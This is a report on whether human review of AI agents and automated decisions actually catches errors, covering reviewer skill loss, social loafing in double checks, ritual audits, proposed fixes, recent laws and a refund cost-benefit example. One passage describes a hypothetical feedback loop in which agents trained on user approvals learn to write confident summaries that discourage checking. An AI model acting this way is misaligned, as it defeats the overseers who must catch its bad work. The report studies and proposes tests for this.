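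It is plausible that reviewing agents' actions wears down skill, but the evidence is thin. Much of it comes from developers' own accounts and research on other uses of AI, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show that people become worse at spotting a wrong command. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a longer plan is already under way. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show whether people manage it. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically and also interrupt somewhat more often, which could be a sign of either adaptation or declining skill.

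An organisation can test for skill loss by having reviewers do some of the underlying work without AI every few months. If their scores fall while the scores of colleagues who still do the work by hand stay steady, reviewing is probably eroding their skill. If their unaided work is still good but they miss planted errors, retraining them would waste money.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, so the agents could learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. The paper does not report that this has happened. A developer could test for it by having an old and a new version of an agent describe the same planted faults. If reviewers miss more of the faults when the new version describes them, the agent has become better at getting approval for bad work.

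### Two people checking the same item

A common response to missed faults is a second reviewer. If one person catches 70% of faults and another does equally well independently, together they catch 91%:

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

But people who know somebody else is checking may make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek tested for this by having participants search 320 images, made to look like mammograms, for the letter E. The images were blurred, and participants used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, so software could record where they looked and for how long. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. In the first experiment, second inspectors did not see what the first had marked.

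Inspectors in pairs showed no sign of loafing. Each block of 80 images contained nine targets. People working alone found 3.6 of them, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1, and these differences could be due to chance. Together, a pair found 6.4 targets (71%), compared with 40% for one person. That is slightly more than the 64% expected from two people who each worked alone. The second inspection therefore added about 1.9 targets per block to the first inspector's total. It also added false alarms, which rose from 1.6 per participant to 3.0 per pair over the whole session.

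In the second experiment, second inspectors saw the first inspector's marks. They spent significantly less time searching but found about as many targets as first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs again found more than individuals.

A second check can be much less effective when the first checker is very reliable. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which the second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. Having two people check at the same time may be even less effective. In one simulation of a chemical plant, two people monitoring an automated system together verified no more of its decisions than one person did alone.

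Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a case closer to AI review, in which the first checker was a machine. Forty-two students inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects, half of them alone and half after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks but missed 5 of the 24 in the last. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those 5 on average, while students working alone found 4.2, so the first group missed about twice as many.

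Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and took their time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group moved the mouse just as thoroughly but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a log of review times would not have revealed the problem.

Social loafing may not be the reason, however. The students working alone had 96 defects to find, while those with the robot had only 5 unmarked ones, all near the end, so the low-prevalence effect could have produced the same result. The researchers also advertised the two versions as separate studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. Whether the cause is loafing or low prevalence, a person who checks after a good machine will probably catch a smaller share of its errors than the same person would catch alone. The person was still useful in this experiment, because all 5 defects would otherwise have got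 through.

An organisation can test whether reviewers rely on one another by hiding the earlier verdict on a random half of the planted errors. It can also tell reviewers that they are the only check on some items, and compare their catch rates on those items with their rates on the rest. This statement should be true. For instance, the organisation could switch off the other check for those items while making sure that none of them can take effect.

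### Objections that cost the reviewer or lead nowhere

A reviewer may notice a fault and approve the item anyway. Cigna tracked how many cases its doctors handled, and a clerk with a similar target loses time with every rejection. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of AI agents have a conflict of interest even without a target, because they want the agent to finish the task but are also supposed to stop it when necessary. They recommend separating the two roles where possible.

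The test is to ask clerks for two verdicts, their official decision and a confidential opinion that managers can't trace to them. If clerks privately flag 60% of planted errors but officially reject only 25%, they can spot errors well enough, but either lack the authority to reject them or expect to be penalized for it. A few interviews should show which.

The last possibility is that reviewers reject faulty items but nothing happens afterwards. OpenAI's testers voiced unease about an update to GPT-4o, and the company launched it anyway. An organisation can check for this by tracing what happened after each of 50 recent rejections of real items. If 20 led to a change and 15 of those changes worked, only 30% of the rejections were effective, and doubling the catch rate would achieve less than acting on the rejections that reviewers already make.

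### Why organisations keep reviews that do nothing

These tests explain why a review fails, but not why an organisation keeps it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders regard them as proper. Having the expected procedures helps a school or hospital attract money, staff and trust, whether or not the procedures improve its work. If a procedure gets in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper while staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, because it could reveal that staff don't follow the procedure.

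Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), which examines the rapid growth of auditing in Britain. He argued that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system of controls, with the right documents and signatures, but spend little time on the work the controls are for. These checks reassure outsiders. When something goes wrong, people tend to call for more auditing, so the practice can spread even if no one has shown that it helps.

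On this account, a company with a ritual review will count approvals and training certificates but won't measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, and it will respond to an incident by requiring another signature. Many companies probably fit this description, but so would one that had never thought of measuring its reviewers or didn't know how. To tell them apart, an evaluator can offer the owner of a review step an inexpensive planted-error test and ask beforehand which result would lead to a change. If no result would, the step exists for some reason other than catching errors.

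A review may be worth keeping even if the reviewers catch nothing, because it can deter carelessness. This defence is weak when software produces the items. A software agent that issues refunds does not take more care because a clerk will check its work, though the people who maintain it might. Withdrawing the review from whole teams would measure whether they do.

The other defence of human review is accountability, since somebody has to answer for each decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) studied how people assign responsibility to control-room operators. In one case the automation dictated what the operator did, so by the paper's measure the operator had no causal responsibility for the outcome. Outside observers, such as managers, still assigned the operator a great deal of responsibility. A powerless reviewer therefore gives the organisation someone to blame, which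 may suit it, but that person could not have changed the result. Gaube and colleagues likewise criticise oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Holding the manager who chose the AI system and set its limits accountable would be fairer and cheaper, and that manager has a reason to find out whether the review works.

### Repairs and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support overseers, from scheduled breaks to software prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" These proposals are based on earlier research, but most have not been tested in a trial with AI agents that compares outcomes with and without them.

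Of the fixes tried, replacing human approval with an automatic check has had the strongest result. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, a classifier blocked 89% and human testers blocked 13.6%. The gap is so large that better-motivated testers probably would not have closed it. The result applies only to dangers visible in the command, not to misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

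Direct evidence also supports planting errors regularly and giving reviewers feedback on them. In students, this improved detection only of targets of the same kind, so an organisation that uses planted errors to improve review should keep changing the type of error. It should also keep a separate set of planted errors, without feedback, for measurement. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but nobody seems to have tested this. They also warn that records of missed errors are a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use these records to rate staff, reviewers have a reason to look for the planted errors and neglect everything else.

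Asking reviewers to make their own judgement first is popular, but the evidence for it is weaker than that popularity suggests. In the heart-sound trial, doctors who wrote down a view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than the others. Cymek's review of the research offers more support for a slightly different remedy, which is hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second. In simulated checks of chemical products, second inspectors cut their effort when they could see a reliable colleague's ratings, but not when the ratings were hidden. A study of mammograms found that hiding the first radiologist's result led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms. Hiding the first verdict therefore seems worth doing when a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm.

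Some indirect evidence supports sending reviewers only the items the AI is unsure about. In a test of a tool for clinical trial plans, experts found errors only among the answers the AI was least sure about, though they checked few others. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses than about checking everything, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors. Reviewers who see only uncertain items will miss errors the AI is confident about, so they still need to fully check a random sample of the confident items.

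Asking reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions remains largely untested. An agent would complete a whole unit of work, such as a set of related file changes, and then ask for one review. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that larger decisions get more attention, but a rejected plan may have been sound. Reviewers can also miss one harmful change among 50 harmless ones in a large batch. A developer could test this approach by planting the same faults in single requests and in batches, then comparing what share of the faults reviewers catch and how long they take.

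No trial discussed here isolates the effect of giving reviewers the power to stop an item. The closest is the credit-slider experiment, where more discretion improved credit outcomes only for obscure customers, about whom the suppliers could add information. More power should help most where reviewers' confidential verdicts are much better than their official ones, and hardly at all where reviewers cannot see the faults.

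All of these fixes have drawbacks that an interface designer may notice before any benefit. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A company that judges a new review screen by user satisfaction could therefore reject the version that works.

### What the law asks for

Some laws now include tests of whether human involvement is real. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that companies use to "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that presume such influence if the software produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the employer looks at it before or during the decision. To rebut this presumption, an employer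 must show that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Decisions that went against the software also count as evidence.

The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the review was good or whether anyone discriminated. If the law applies, the employer must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what part the tool played. An applicant who asks for a human review should get confirmation within 10 days and a completed review within 45, and AI may not assist in it. According to a legal update on the August draft by the law firm Seyfarth, the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of the person who made the first decision, and the statute requires a review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

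An employer could meet every item on Colorado's list and still follow the software's score. The 50 analysts who worked with Claude Code had an hour, full authority and relevant training, and the agent's recommendation still moved their analytical choices by 72 percentage points. Decisions against the software are also weak evidence of independent review, because an employer can produce them by rejecting a few recommendations at random. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that an output counts as material influence only if it is a non-trivial factor and affects the outcome. Randomising the recommendation on closed applications would measure that effect. If recruiters chose the same people whatever the tool recommended, that would be much better evidence than a file of signed forms.

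The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that the rules were not yet final in early December. A court order in a challenge by xAI also suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gave businesses nothing concrete to plan around. California's rules start on the same day and exclude tools whose output a person properly reviews. For the review to count, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

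Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule with token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so the score's influence on the result also matters.

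Article 14 of the EU AI Act focuses on the overseer's ability to catch errors and act on them. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately. Research on double-checking supports keeping the checks separate, since a second person who sees the first verdict may search less.

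| Law | Applies from | Strongest evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement suspended | Notes of what else the decision-maker examined, and a small effect when recommendations are random |
| California's rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | The same notes, and planted errors that reviewers corrected on their own authority |
| EU data protection, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | Reasons for each decision that draw on facts outside the score, and changed decisions that took effect |
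| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Catch and false-alarm rates under normal workload, and a working stop function |

No regulator has said that the measurements in the last column are sufficient. They go beyond the documents that these laws mention, which a company should also keep.

### When to keep, change or remove a review step

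The decision starts with a calculation for each option, including no review at all:

net benefit = harm prevented − harm from false alarms − cost of reviewing

In the refund example, suppose 1% of the 200,000 proposed refunds are wrong and each wrong one costs the shop $150. Clerks wrongly refuse 0.5% of the sound refunds, and each of these refusals costs $30 in complaints and lost business. A normal review costs 50 cents. A review with the order history takes four times as long and costs $2. A clerk's refusal is final.

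| Option | Harm prevented | False alarms | Reviewing | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Present review of every refund | $60,000 | $29,700 | $100,000 | −$69,700 |
| Order history for every refund | $240,000 | $29,700 | $400,000 | −$189,700 |
| Order history for the least certain 10% | $126,000 | $2,800 | $40,000 | +$83,200 |

The present review loses money. The planted-error test estimated a catch rate of 20%, but even at 26%, the top of its interval, the review would lose about $52,000. Giving clerks the order history for every refund would fix the fault the diagnosis found, but it would make the loss much bigger because the shop would pay for 198,000 careful checks of sound refunds.

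If the tenth of refunds with the software's lowest confidence scores contains 60% of the wrong ones, and clerks working at a normal pace catch 70% of these, the last option would prevent 840 wrong refunds a year. That is more than twice as many as the present review prevents, for less than half the cost, so the shop should change the step.

The general rule is to keep a step if its net benefit is clearly positive and no affordable change would do better. If it is negative or too uncertain to call, the organisation should look for a repair that fits the diagnosed cause, and remove the step if no such repair pays for itself. Two conditions come before this calculation:

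- If the law requires the step, removal is not an option. If the shop's agent decided on loans instead of refunds, the shop would compare only the lawful kinds of review and choose the one that prevents the most harm for its cost, even if all of them lost money.
- If a single fault could be disastrous, the average loss is the wrong figure to use. The shop might require approval for every refund above $5,000, however certain the software is, until planted errors show that an automatic limit stops the bad ones.

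After the change, the shop should fully check a random 500 of the unflagged refunds. If its assumptions are right, about two of them will be wrong. Finding ten would mean that the software's high-confidence decisions are wrong more often than assumed, and that the clerks are checking the wrong tenth of refunds. The shop should also keep measuring the share of flagged refunds that are wrong, which starts at 6%. The review pays for itself as long as that share stays above about 2%.
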